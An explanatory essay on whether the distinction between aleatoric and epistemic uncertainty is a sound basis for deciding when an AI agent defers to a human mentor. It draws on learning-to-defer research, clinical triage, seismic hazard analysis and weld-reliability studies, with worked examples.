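# Whether the difference between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty matters for deciding to defer

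## Deferring to a mentor and the two kinds of uncertainty

Machine-learning researchers say that an automated system defers when it passes a hard decision to somebody else. For example, a triage program might call a doctor, a household robot might ask its owner for help, or a software agent might hand a task back to a person. Asking has drawbacks, so the system needs a rule for when to do it. Many proposed rules depend on the source of the system's uncertainty. Under these rules, the system should ask when it lacks knowledge and go ahead on its own when the outcome is a matter of chance. Engineers who study risk and reliability have long argued that this division depends on which model an analyst chooses and what the analyst can observe. If they are right, a deferral rule based on the division depends partly on a modelling choice.

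When a patient arrives at an emergency department with acute bleeding in the stomach or gut, somebody has to decide whether to admit them or send them home. The Glasgow-Blatchford score, a standard risk score for this decision, uses nine variables. Physicians can draw on more information, which is why *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) used this decision to study what doctors know that an algorithm does not. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of whether the patient takes anticoagulants (blood thinners), which the score leaves out. Suppose a program's prediction from the nine variables is uncertain for some patient. The program can recommend admission or discharge anyway, or it can call a physician. Emergency physicians already have a heavy workload and frequent interruptions, as Pugnana and colleagues point out,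 so the program cannot call about every patient.

### Agent, mentor and the cost of asking

In this example, the program is the agent, the system that must either act itself or defer. The physician is the mentor, the person or system that can decide for the agent or advise it. The agent defers when it hands the current decision to the mentor, or when it asks the mentor and follows the answer.

A loss is a number for how bad an outcome is, and the expected loss of an action is its average loss under the agent's current probabilities. Suppose sending home a patient who needs a hospital bed is a loss of 10, and admitting one who doesn't need it is a loss of 1. If the agent thinks this patient has a 20 per cent chance of needing a bed, discharge has an expected loss of 0.2 × 10 = 2, and admission has an expected loss of 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. Asking the physician takes time, money or attention, which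 must be counted as a loss in the same units. If interrupting the physician is a tenth as bad as an unnecessary admission, asking has a loss of 0.1.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, give the set-up a general form. The agent sees inputs $x$ and must predict the true answer $y$. If it answers $\hat y$ itself, the loss is $\ell(x,y,\hat y)$. If it defers, the mentor answers $m$, and the loss is $\ell_{\exp}(x,y,m)$, which can include a charge for the query. Write $r(x)=1$ when the agent defers and $r(x)=0$ when it acts. The two of them together then have an expected loss of

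$$L=\mathbb{E}\big[(1-r(x))\,\ell(x,y,\hat y)+r(x)\,\ell_{\exp}(x,y,m)\big].$$

In this set-up, the mentor may see more than $x$. Anything the mentor knows about the case that the agent does not, such as the blood thinners, is side information. The rule $r$, however, can use only $x$. The agent has to decide whether to ask before it learns what the mentor would say, and Mozannar and Sontag identify this as the hard part of the task.

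### Two coins with the same odds

*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) uses a pair of coins to illustrate the two kinds of uncertainty. Suppose the agent calls heads or tails before each toss and loses 1 if it is wrong. It knows that one coin is fair, but it knows nothing about the other, which could favour either side to any degree. By symmetry, the agent gives heads a probability of one half in both cases, so its expected loss is one half whichever side it calls.

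The uncertainty about the fair coin is aleatoric (engineers also write "aleatory"), meaning that the modeller attributes it to chance and does not expect to reduce it. The other coin adds epistemic uncertainty, which the modeller attributes to missing knowledge and thinks data or a better model could reduce. The other coin usually has aleatoric uncertainty too, because someone who learned its exact bias would still have to guess the next toss.

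What separates the coins mathematically is a second layer of probability. Let $\alpha$ be the probability that a coin lands heads. For the fair coin, all of the agent's belief sits on $\alpha=1/2$. For the unknown coin, it spreads evenly over every value from 0 to 1. A probability distribution like this, over what the right probability is, is a second-order distribution. The agent gets its probability of heads by averaging $\alpha$ over that distribution, and for the unknown coin the average is

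$$\int_0^1 \alpha\,d\alpha=\tfrac12,$$

exactly as for the fair one. The averaging wipes out the difference. In other words, the total uncertainty, meaning the uncertainty of the agent's overall prediction with no division by source, is the same for both coins, though there are formulas, usually in terms of entropy, that divide it into an aleatoric and an epistemic part.

The difference comes back as soon as there is evidence. Suppose each coin lands heads eight times in ten tosses. The agent still gives the fair coin a probability of one half of landing heads on the next toss. For the unknown coin, Bayes' rule shifts the agent's uniform prior towards heads, and the probability becomes (8 + 1)/(10 + 2), or three quarters.

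### The case for deferring on epistemic uncertainty only

An early version of the proposal comes from reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. In *Uncertainty-Aware Action Advising for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Da Silva, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues (2020) let such an agent ask a demonstrator for advice a limited number of times. The agent's network produces several separate estimates of how good each action is. When the estimates differ by more than a set threshold, the agent asks the demonstrator and follows its advice. Otherwise it follows its own policy. The difference between the estimates is a proxy for epistemic uncertainty, because the estimates converge as the agent gains experience. They leave out aleatoric uncertainty because it comes from the randomness of the environment, and collecting more samples reduces only the uncertainty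 that comes from a lack of information. One of their test environments, a grid with holes, has some of this randomness. An agent next to a hole has a 25 per cent chance of falling in, whichever way it moves. A demonstrator might have steered it away earlier, but has no useful advice for that step.

Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026) make the same proposal for robots in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*. They work on models that turn camera images and a written instruction into a robot's movements, and they want the robot to call for help or request more demonstrations in situations that its training data support poorly. Such a robot's uncertainty is aleatoric when, for example, its human demonstrators solved a task in several valid ways. This is a further reason for the robot to go ahead without asking when its uncertainty is aleatoric. If it is uncertain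 whether to lift a cup by the handle or by the rim, and both work, it doesn't need help.

The coins put numbers on the argument. Take a mentor who has tossed both of them thousands of times and will tell the agent the bias of either. With the unknown coin, the agent can then call the likelier side, and its expected loss drops from one half to

$$\int_0^1 \min(\alpha,1-\alpha)\,d\alpha=\tfrac14.$$

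If the agent asks about the fair coin, the mentor reports a bias of one half, which the agent already knew, so its expected loss doesn't change. An agent that can ask only one question should therefore ask about the unknown coin, even though it was equally uncertain about how each coin would land.

A standard Bayesian objection to this is that a decision depends only on the overall probabilities, so the source of the uncertainty doesn't matter. Hüllermeier and Waegeman grant that this may be true for an agent that must choose immediately. But they reply that agents can often refuse or delay a decision, or try to reduce their uncertainty first, and deferring is one way to do this.

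In medicine, the distinction also matters because of how clinicians respond to a machine's suggestions and who is responsible for the decision. LaRocco, Tan and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Clinician's Veto* that an AI system that prescribes drugs without a doctor reviewing each prescription should stop and call a clinician whenever its confidence is low. The kind of uncertainty then determines what the clinician sees. If evidence supports several treatments and the literature favours none, the system should show a summary of the options. If the system has seen too few similar patients, it should show no recommendation, because clinicians tend to follow a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong, and here the suggestion would have no validated basis. The 136 US prescribers they surveyed leaned the same way. LaRocco and colleagues would also make the clinician responsible for the judgement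 call and the developer responsible for gaps in the system's knowledge. This is a more modest position than "defer on epistemic uncertainty only", since a clinician takes over in both situations.

### What the proposal assumes about the mentor

The coin argument works because the mentor knew only the coin's bias. Suppose instead that the fair coin has already landed and is now under a cup, and that the mentor saw the result before it was covered. The agent still gives heads a probability of one half, and no amount of practice with this coin will improve on that. But asking the mentor one question now reduces the agent's expected loss from one half to zero.

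So "the agent cannot reduce this uncertainty" implies "the agent has no reason to ask" only if the mentor cannot reduce it either. Keller and colleagues come close to stating this condition when they write that referral brings no expected gain where irreducible randomness "affects both policies alike". Assuming this is reasonable in their experiments, where the robot refers cases to a stronger policy whose advantage lies mainly in broader training. It is much less safe where the mentor can see something that the agent cannot.

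Pugnana and colleagues have a small example with a medical reading. Two yes-or-no features together determine which of four labels is correct. The agent sees only one of them, a summary of the patient's vital signs. The physician gets the other from the patient's oral history. Given its own feature, the agent faces two labels at even odds, and a million more records of vital signs would only confirm the even odds. By the usual test that is aleatoric uncertainty. The physician's feature removes it completely. (A physician who had *only* the oral history would face even odds as well. In this example the agent has to ask for the missing feature and combine it with its own, because handing over the whole decision gains nothing.)

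The standard advice for agents built on language models already departs from the premise that aleatoric uncertainty can't be reduced. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) defines aleatoric uncertainty as irreducible noise or ambiguity in the task, such as an instruction with several valid readings. It then recommends asking the user what the instruction meant, which removes the uncertainty because the user knows the answer. Lin and colleagues still find the distinction useful for choosing a remedy, using clarification for ambiguity and retrieval or deferral for missing facts.

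A defender of the proposal could reply that how the coin under the cup landed and what the user meant are both settled facts, so the agent's uncertainty about them was epistemic all along. That may be right, but the label then depends on what somebody else can see, which the agent cannot determine from its own data. This raises the question of whether the split is well defined, meaning that two competent analysts looking at the same agent and the same case would have to classify its uncertainty the same way. A separate question is whether a deferral rule needs the split or could simply compare the expected loss of acting with the expected loss of asking. How sharp the distinction is may not determine how useful it is for deciding when to defer.

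### Uncertain, reducible, and reducible by this mentor now

When arguing about deferral, it is easy to confuse three questions that can have different answers: whether the agent is uncertain, whether its uncertainty could be reduced, and whether this mentor can reduce it now.

Whether the agent is uncertain depends only on its overall prediction, and on that score the two coins are equal.

Whether uncertainty can be reduced depends on which remedies are allowed, such as more data of the same kind, a new measurement, a better model, or another person. *Position* (2025), an essay on uncertainty in language-model agents, considers a chatbot that can ask its user follow-up questions. According to an argument from engineering that it discusses, the chatbot's uncertainty is reducible and epistemic until it decides to stop asking. After that, the uncertainty is irreducible and aleatoric, unless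 the chatbot thinks of another question. The label changes only because the chatbot's plans change, since the user's problem stays the same.

Whether a mentor can reduce the uncertainty now depends on the particular mentor and when the help is needed. Uncertainty about the unknown coin is epistemic, and a hundred tosses would reduce it considerably, but a mentor who has never handled the coin can't help predict the next toss. Lin and colleagues make the same point about users: asking them for facts they may not know uses up their patience and leaves the agent as ignorant as before. Help can also come too late. New demonstrations next week may improve a robot's later attempts at a task, but they can't stop it from dropping a glass today.

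*Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026), a paper on training systems to defer, ties the decision to how much better the expert would handle the case than the model. Deferral is useful only to that extent, so the cases to pass on are those that are ambiguous in a way that favours the expert. When a bleeding patient's nine variables conflict, calling the physician helps if the physician can find out about the blood thinners, but not if the physician has only the same nine variables and no better way of reading them.

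## Why engineers say the classification depends on the model

Engineers who study earthquakes and structural failure estimate the chance that a bridge, a pipe or a reactor building will fail, usually from little data. They often want to know how much of their uncertainty more data would remove. In their experience, two analysts with the same information can arrive at the same overall chance of failure and still divide the uncertainty behind it differently between aleatoric and epistemic.

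### A definition that mentions the modeller

Most of the engineering debate refers back to *Aleatory or epistemic?* (2009), by Armen Der Kiureghian and Ove Ditlevsen, who work on the reliability of structures. Like the definitions given earlier, the paper classifies uncertainty by whether the modeller sees a way to reduce it. The answer depends on who the modeller is and what means they have, so two people who model the same bridge can classify its uncertainties differently without either being wrong.

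Some later writers cite Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen but leave out the modeller's role and treat the classification as a fact about the world. Baker, in *Aleatoric uncertainty*, a glossary entry that cites only their paper, defines the term as randomness that "cannot be reduced through additional sources of information". Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026), in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, describe aleatory uncertainty as a property of the structure that stays the same however much data anyone collects.

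The difference matters even in very simple models. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen examined one in which a structure fails when the load on it exceeds its resistance. Suppose the resistance depends on the strength of the concrete in a bridge that hasn't been built yet. The engineer can test old batches of concrete to learn how much their strength varies, but can't test a batch that doesn't exist. By Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen's definition, that uncertainty is aleatory. Once the bridge is built, its concrete has a particular strength, which the engineer could measure by drilling out a core and crushing it. Until someone does that, the engineer's probabilities are the same as before, but the uncertainty is now epistemic.

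Faber (2005), in *On the Treatment of Uncertainties and Probabilities in Engineering Decision Analysis*, says that uncertainties can change type over time and with the scale of the model. Soil illustrates the effect of scale. A National Academies report on flood risk lists soil properties as natural variabilities because analysts assume they are random in space, and it describes this kind of randomness as irreducible "by assumption". The assumption is sensible for a levee many kilometres long, since nobody will drill everywhere, but a few boreholes would resolve the uncertainty about the ground under one pumping station.

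Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen still keep the labels. They think sorting the uncertainties *within* a model is useful because it shows which ones an engineer could reduce, and they warn that sorting them incorrectly can hide statistical dependence between events.

### Two models of the same earthquakes

Earthquake engineering has the clearest example of how the choice of model affects the classification. Someone who designs a nuclear plant needs to know how likely strong shaking is at the site. A probabilistic seismic hazard analysis produces a hazard curve, which gives the yearly probability that shaking will exceed each level. If the analysts keep epistemic uncertainty separate, they get a family of curves, one for each set of assumptions they consider about things such as the faults and the ground. Each curve has a weight, and the weighted average is the mean hazard. The analysts can also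 draw percentile curves, which engineers call fractile curves. At any level of shaking, they are 95 per cent confident that the true probability is no higher than the 95th-percentile curve.

A US expert group, the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee, advised analysts to keep aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty strictly separate and to show users the full epistemic range. In 1997, a panel of the US National Research Council reviewed that advice in *Treatment of Uncertainty* and asked whether the classification is unique and whether anyone needs it.

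On whether the classification is unique, the panel compared two models of a site in the eastern United States. In one, earthquakes strike at random, at a constant rate, anywhere in a broad zone. In the other, they come from faults whose number, location, length and stress are uncertain. Because geologists know so little about the faults there, the total uncertainty and the mean hazard are about the same in both models. But the epistemic part is much larger in the fault model, so the percentile curves are very different.

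An invented region with round numbers makes it easy to see why. Divide the region into ten equal cells, with the plant in one of them, and suppose that a strong earthquake hits some cell with a probability of 1 in 100 each year. In the random model, every cell is equally likely each time. The plant's yearly probability is then 1 in 1,000, and the analyst has no epistemic uncertainty about it. In the fault model, all the earthquakes come from one fault, which lies in one of the ten cells, and nobody knows which. The plant's yearly probability is now either 1 in 100 (if the fault is in its cell) or zero. The analyst gives these a 10 per cent and a 90 per cent chance, so the mean is

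$$0.1\times\tfrac{1}{100}+0.9\times 0=\tfrac{1}{1000}.$$

The two models give the same answer for the coming year, but their percentiles are far apart:

| Yearly probability of a strong earthquake at the plant | Random model | Fault model |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Median | 1 in 1,000 | 0 |
| 95th percentile | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |

Suppose a regulator requires strengthening whenever the 95th percentile is above 1 in 500. The owner has to strengthen the plant if the analyst used the fault model, but not if the analyst used the random one. If the regulator instead requires strengthening whenever the median is above 1 in 2,000, the owner has to strengthen the plant only if the analyst used the random model. A limit on the mean leads to the same decision under both models.

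The National Academies panel drew the same conclusion for real studies. Decisions based on percentile curves, unlike those based on the mean, depend on an "essentially arbitrary choice" about how much epistemic uncertainty to put in the model. The panel made an exception for projects where the mean itself may change during the structure's lifetime. The committee had noted that designers sometimes prefer the median hazard, which is a percentile curve, because it is more stable, but the panel could find no clear rationale for that practice in the committee's report.

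The fault model's division can be challenged in the same way, even though earthquakes really do come from faults. Whether a given fault slips next year depends on the current state of the rock, which is also unmeasured. The panel thought it reasonable to read *all* the probabilities in a hazard analysis as the analyst's uncertainty about the actual state of the earth, and on that reading nearly everything is epistemic. The committee had itself conceded that the division is "somewhat arbitrary" in this field, and had cited the statisticians de Finetti and de Groot for the view that all uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge. The panel concluded that the classification is ambiguous unless one accepts that view, which leaves only the epistemic category.

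Liou and Abrahamson (2024), in *The Role of Epistemic Uncertainty Estimations in Seismic Safety Decision Making*, define aleatory variability as the variability that comes from earthquake effects the model leaves out. A simpler model leaves out more, so it has more aleatory variability and less epistemic uncertainty. Douglas (2017), in *Transfer of aleatory to epistemic uncertainty within earthquake ground motion prediction*, illustrates how uncertainty shifts from aleatory to epistemic as methods for predicting ground motion become more sophisticated.

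Liou and Abrahamson also point out that for the simpler models, the true hazard generally lies outside the epistemic range, although users commonly assume it lies within it. In the invented region, if there really is a single fault, the plant's true probability is either zero or 1 in 100. The random model's range is a single value, 1 in 1,000, which is wrong in both cases. A small epistemic uncertainty can therefore mean either that the analyst knows a lot or that the model is crude. An agent that asks for help only when its epistemic uncertainty is high would ask less with a cruder model, which is the opposite of what it should do.

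### Relabelling the inputs of a weld model

A common reply is that ambiguous labels are harmless if they don't affect a study's conclusions. Unwin, Eslinger and Johnson tested this at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in *Robustness of RISMC Insights under Alternative Aleatory/Epistemic Uncertainty Classifications* (2012), as part of a US programme on extending the life of nuclear plants.

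Engineers used a model of a weld in the pipework of a pressurised-water reactor, where the weld metal can crack slowly under stress in hot water. The model draws a time at which a crack starts, calculates how deep it has grown after 60 years, and uses that depth to calculate the pressure at which the weld would rupture. Most of its inputs are physical quantities, such as the strength of the metal or the residual stress, which is the stress left in the joint by welding. These inputs can be hard to label as aleatory or epistemic. Residual stress, for example, varies from weld to weld, which seems aleatory, but any particular weld has one value that the analyst doesn't know, which seems epistemic.

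The simulation had two loops. The outer loop drew 3,000 sets of values for the inputs that the analysts had labelled epistemic. For each set, the inner loop drew 3,000 sets of values for the aleatory inputs, so each way of labelling the inputs produced nine million rupture pressures. Unwin and colleagues tried eight labellings. In one, all the main inputs were aleatory, and in another they were all epistemic, although the moment when a crack starts and its position around the pipe stayed random throughout. Five more were mixtures. Every input kept the same probability distribution across these seven, so only the labels changed. The eighth gave two inputs both kinds of uncertainty, by letting them vary at random around values that were themselves uncertain.

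Unwin and colleagues then compared four forms of output that somebody might use to make a decision:

| Form of output | How to get it | Effect of changing the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled | Put all nine million pressures in one distribution | Virtually none |
| Distribution of means | Average each inner loop, then look at the spread of the averages | A cautious estimate moves by more than 30 megapascals |
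| Distribution of percentiles | Take a low percentile of each inner loop, then look at the spread | Substantial, though somewhat smaller at the 25th percentile |
| Scatter plots | Plot several inner loops side by side | The plots look different |

Changing the labels moved the safety estimate by 30 megapascals, about twice the model's operating pressure of 15.5 megapascals. The estimate is the average rupture pressure that the analysts are 95 per cent confident the weld would exceed. The results fell into two clusters, depending mainly on how the analysts had labelled the residual stress. The lowest percentiles were difficult to compare because about 17 per cent of the simulated pressures were zero, meaning that a crack had gone right through the wall.

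The pooled output hardly moved. For example, the share of simulated welds that cracked within 60 years stayed between 96.17 and 96.26 per cent in the seven labellings with identical distributions. Unwin and colleagues admit that this may be a trivial result, and the mathematics explains why. Let $Y$ be the rupture pressure and let $U$ stand for all the inputs in the outer loop. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[Y]=\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{E}[Y\mid U]\big],\qquad \operatorname{Var}(Y)=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}(Y\mid U)\big]}_{\text{aleatory}}+\underbrace{\operatorname{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[Y\mid U]\big)}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

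The mean and the total variance on the left are the same whichever inputs the analyst puts in $U$. If the analyst moves an input from the inner loop to the outer one, the epistemic term grows or stays the same, and the aleatory term falls by the same amount. The stability of the pooled output therefore follows from the equation, without a computer test. The test measures how much the other outputs change in a realistic model, with labels that engineers dispute.

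The test was limited to one weld and several input distributions that Unwin and colleagues chose only for the demonstration. They conclude that if analysts want to keep the distinction in models like this one, they need a more defensible basis for assigning the labels, because the analysts' conclusions will probably depend on the labels. *On the separation of aleatory and epistemic uncertainties in probabilistic assessments* (2016) similarly warns that labelling the inputs and then separating them in two-loop simulations can mislead readers about the upper and lower bounds on a probability.

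### The case for keeping the two apart

Many engineers still recommend separate treatment. Li and colleagues argue that mixing the two can bias an analysis and make its results easy to misread. Their main example is again a structure with a resistance and a load. The resistance has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, and the load has a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 4. If both are normally distributed and the engineer knows these four numbers exactly, the probability of failure is

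$$P_f=\Phi\!\left(-\frac{50-20}{\sqrt{10^2+4^2}}\right)\approx 0.0027,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. In practice the engineer has estimated the four numbers from limited data. When Li and colleagues let each of them vary with a standard deviation of 20 per cent of its mean, the average probability of failure rose to 0.022, about eight times as high.

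An engineer who used the lower figure could approve an unsafe structure, because that figure omits part of the uncertainty. The figure of 0.022 includes the missing part without separating aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. The National Academies panel made the same point about earthquakes, saying that an analyst must count all the uncertainty to calculate the mean hazard but doesn't have to sort it.

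Separating the two kinds of uncertainty is more useful for deciding what to measure. Li and colleagues recommend first checking how much the probability of failure depends on the uncertain parameters. More data would be of little use if the engineer cares only about the worst case and knowing the parameters better would hardly change it. In their example the worst case would change a lot, so they add five measurements of the resistance and the load. The average resistance is about 44 instead of 50 and the average load is 31 instead of 20, both of which make failure more likely. The 95 per cent interval for the probability of failure was almost zero to 0.16 before the measurements and is 0.004 to 0.24 after them.

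Li and colleagues describe this as a reduction in epistemic uncertainty because the standard deviation of the probability of failure fell from 2.2 to 0.8 times its mean. But the interval got wider in absolute terms. So even with the model fixed, the amount of epistemic uncertainty that remains depends on how one measures it. The five measurements are useful in practice either way, since an engineer who saw them would be much less willing to approve the structure.

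*Alternative metrics for design decisions* (Hickey and Langley, 2022) argues that treating aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty separately can lead to a different design. Engineers normally combine both kinds into one probability of failure. The paper proposes reporting how confident the engineer is that the rate of failure is below some limit, which is an epistemic probability of an aleatory probability. It applies this to the soundproofing of a car and the sway of a tall building in the wind. *A Method for Probabilistic Analysis in Structural Dynamics* (Hickey and Langley, 2023) uses the building again to show how a designer could make decisions with this measure.

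Suppose a car maker has two soundproofing designs, and with either one a given car has a 1 per cent chance of being too noisy. With design A, the engineers are sure that one car in a hundred will be too noisy. With design B, there is a 90 per cent chance that none will be and a 10 per cent chance that one in ten will be. If the company wants to be 95 per cent confident that no more than 2 per cent of its cars are too noisy, it has to choose A, but it couldn't work that out from the 1 per cent figure alone.

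This is a good argument when there is a real population to count. The company will sell thousands of cars, and it can observe the share that are too noisy. *Linking Models and Experiments, Volume 2* makes a similar case for separation. If reliability means the proportion of systems that meet a requirement over the long run, it may be important that the model's inputs contain only aleatory uncertainty. But the 1 per cent figure gives someone buying a single car no reason to prefer A to B.

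Hickey and Langley's result for a single decision is close to what worried the panel and Unwin and colleagues, and they all agree that separating the two kinds of uncertainty can change the decision. This is useful if the engineers have a good reason for their labels, as the car maker does, but it is a defect if another reasonable analyst would have labelled the inputs differently.

Pooling itself is also open to objection, because the mean exists only if the analyst will put probabilities on what they don't know. *The role of epistemic uncertainty in risk analysis* argues that the prominence of probability theory has blurred the difference between variability and lack of information, and attributes to the Bayesian school the claim that a single distribution can represent both. An engineer who rejects that claim can still give bounds. In their example, Li and colleagues let the mean resistance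 range from 45 to 55, with similar ranges for the other three numbers, and find that the probability of failure is between 0.00005 and 0.028. This method gives no average, so a decision has to use the bounds, which depend on which quantities the engineer treated as unknown.

The National Academies panel took a middle position, that the value of separating aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty depends on the stage of the work. Separating them is most useful while experts compare models and explain their doubts to each other. For planning further research, a rough check of which inputs matter may be enough. For the final decision, the panel preferred the mean hazard, along with the mean that each expert would have calculated alone. Each expert's curve is a mean, so it doesn't depend on the type of model the expert used.

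### Relative to a model, but not meaningless

The distinction is still meaningful even though it depends on the model. Once an analyst has fixed the model and listed the possible measurements, each uncertainty has a definite label, and the labels have checkable consequences. An engineer can learn the strength of the concrete in the finished bridge by testing a core, but can't learn the strength of next year's batches by testing last year's. The panel itself accepted that the distinction becomes more stable when everyone refers to the same class of models.

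Dependence on a model is not enough of an objection to the labels, because probabilities depend on a model too. Vrouwenvelder, Beck and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretation of probability in structural safety*, note that engineers often call a probability of failure "nominal" to emphasise that it is conditional on a model and the available observations. An analyst with better information about the faults would calculate a different mean hazard. But the labels can differ even when the information and the mean are the same, as they did in the two earthquake models, which differed in how much of the uncertainty was epistemic. Two analysts who agree on every prediction for the coming year can disagree about the split, and no observation from that year would show which of them was right.

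The same thing can happen with an agent that defers. Suppose two teams each build a program for the patients with stomach bleeding described earlier, using the nine variables of the risk score. For one group of patients, the first team treats the outcome as a matter of chance and estimates that 20 per cent need a hospital bed. The second team has the same records, but its model includes blood thinner use as a variable the program can't observe. It assumes that a quarter of these patients take blood thinners, and that 65 per cent of the patients on blood thinners need a bed, compared with 5 per cent of the rest. Its overall estimate is 0.25 × 0.65 + 0.75 × 0.05, which is also 20 per cent.

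Both programs then defer only on epistemic uncertainty. The first doesn't call the physician because it has no epistemic uncertainty about this patient, while the second has a lot and does call. Yet the patient, the prediction, the physician and the benefit of calling are the same in both cases. With the losses used earlier (10 for wrongly sending a patient home and 1 for an unnecessary admission), a patient with a 5 per cent chance of needing a bed should go home and one with a 65 per cent chance should stay, so the physician's answer would determine whether to admit the patient.

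By Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen's definition, the first team has mislabeled the uncertainty, because it can see a way to reduce it by phoning the physician. A rule that used this definition would avoid the first program's error, but the team would have to work out what the physician could add before it could assign the label.

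## What a learning agent's estimates of the two parts measure

Engineers usually decide by hand which inputs are aleatoric and which are epistemic. A learning agent has to divide its uncertainty for every new case, so it uses a formula. The result depends on the agent's inputs, its model class and, in practice, how many networks it runs, although it can look more objective than an engineer's judgement.

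### The entropy formula

The formula measures uncertainty by entropy. If a prediction gives each outcome $y$ a probability $p(y)$, its entropy in bits is

$$H[p]=-\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y).$$

A certain prediction has an entropy of zero, and an even choice between two outcomes has an entropy of one bit. Let $\theta$ stand for the parameters of the agent's model, such as the bias of a coin or the weights of a neural network. The agent doesn't know $\theta$, but its data give it a probability distribution over the possible values. For an input $x$, its total uncertainty then splits into two terms:

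$$\underbrace{H[p(y\mid x)]}_{\text{total}}=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[H[p(y\mid x,\theta)]\big]}_{\text{"aleatoric"}}+\underbrace{I(y;\theta\mid x)}_{\text{"epistemic"}}.$$

The total is the entropy of the agent's prediction, averaged over the parameters $\theta$. The aleatoric term is the average entropy that would remain if the agent learned the right parameters. The epistemic term is the rest, called mutual information. It is the average number of bits by which learning the parameters would reduce the agent's uncertainty about the outcome. Hüllermeier and Waegeman, who credit this way of separating the two terms to Depeweg and colleagues (2018), describe the same quantity as what the agent would learn about the parameters from the outcome. The variance formula for the weld model has the same structure, with $\theta$ in the outer loop.

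For the unknown coin from the first section, the aleatoric term is the entropy of a toss averaged over every possible bias, which is $1/(2\ln 2)$, or about 0.72 bits. The table compares this coin with the fair coin and with a trick coin that is equally likely to have two heads or two tails.

| Coin | Total (bits) | "Aleatoric" | "Epistemic" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Unknown, before any tosses | 1 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
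| Unknown, after eight heads in ten tosses | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.06 |
| Two heads or two tails | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The agent knows nothing about the unknown coin's bias, yet its epistemic uncertainty is only 0.28 bits. It knows more about the trick coin, which always lands on the same side, but its epistemic uncertainty about that coin is a full bit. One objection from Wimmer and colleagues (2023), listed by Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2026) in *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms*, is that mutual information is not at its maximum when the agent is completely ignorant. This is arguably a strength for deferral, because a mentor who knows which trick coin it is can predict every toss, while one who knows the unknown coin's bias will usually still have to guess.

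In the third row, ten tosses raised aleatoric uncertainty from 0.72 to 0.75 bits, even though it is supposed to be the part that data don't affect. The number in the table is only the agent's current estimate of how much uncertainty will remain.

### The same ignorance under two labels

The split depends on the agent's inputs. Suppose $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent fair bits, and $Y$ is their exclusive-or, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match. An agent that sees only $X_1$ faces even odds on $Y$ however many examples it collects, like the agent that saw only a patient's vital signs. The formula gives one bit of aleatoric uncertainty and, after enough data, no epistemic uncertainty. A mentor who sees both bits and knows the rule has no uncertainty about $Y$.

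Now suppose the agent also sees $X_2$ but has no examples yet, and considers all 16 possible rules for turning two bits into one equally likely. It still gives $Y=1$ a probability of one half. But each rule determines $Y$ exactly, so the aleatoric term is zero and the whole bit of uncertainty is epistemic. This uncertainty disappears once the agent has seen an example of each of the four input combinations.

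Hüllermeier and Waegeman conclude that both kinds of uncertainty depend on the setting, meaning the inputs, the outcomes, the model class and the data-generating process. In their example, two groups of points overlap when plotted along one feature and separate when a second is added. They expect extra features generally to lower aleatoric uncertainty, and to raise epistemic uncertainty because the agent has a harder rule to learn. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating classifiers, adds that extra features lower aleatoric uncertainty only on average. For example, when a customer seems almost certain not to buy, learning one more fact can move the agent's estimate of the chance of a purchase to about even.

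The agent's epistemic uncertainty also depends on its model class, the set of rules it allows. Suppose it has seen three of the four combinations and must predict the fourth. If it allows all 16 rules, it still has a full bit of epistemic uncertainty. If it allows only rules that are constant, copy one bit or compare the two (or the opposites of these), the three examples determine the answer and it has no epistemic uncertainty. The earthquake models showed the same dependence, but here it affects a formula that an agent can apply automatically.

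### Three ways to reduce uncertainty

An agent can reduce its uncertainty by collecting more data of the same kind, using a wider model class, or making a new observation of the present case. Each of the following agents gives $Y=1$ a probability of one half, but each needs a different remedy.

| Agent | "Aleatoric" (bits) | "Epistemic" (bits) | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees both bits, allows every rule, has no examples | 0 | 1 | More examples |
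| Sees both bits, can only add up a separate effect for each, has plenty of examples | 1 | 0 | A wider model class |
| Sees only the first bit, has plenty of examples | 1 | 0 | Looking at the second bit |

The additive agent in the second row cannot represent the exclusive-or, so its best prediction is always one half. With enough data it becomes sure of its parameters, and all of its uncertainty then counts as aleatoric under the entropy formula. Hüllermeier and Waegeman call uncertainty about the choice of model class "model uncertainty", and uncertainty about the best model within the class "approximation uncertainty". The formula covers only approximation uncertainty. Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, likewise count the error of a model class that is too narrow as epistemic, and point out that more data won't reduce it.

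Hüllermeier and Waegeman think model uncertainty nearly vanishes for very flexible methods such as deep neural networks, which can represent almost any rule. If so, the problem in the second row is minor for modern systems. The problem in the third row remains, because even a very flexible network can't use a bit it never sees.

The epistemic term is therefore meant to measure how much the first remedy would help, but a mentor often supplies the third, as the physician does by finding out about the blood thinners. If the mentor sees the same inputs as the agent and only has more experience, the epistemic term is much closer to the quantity the agent needs for deciding whether to defer.

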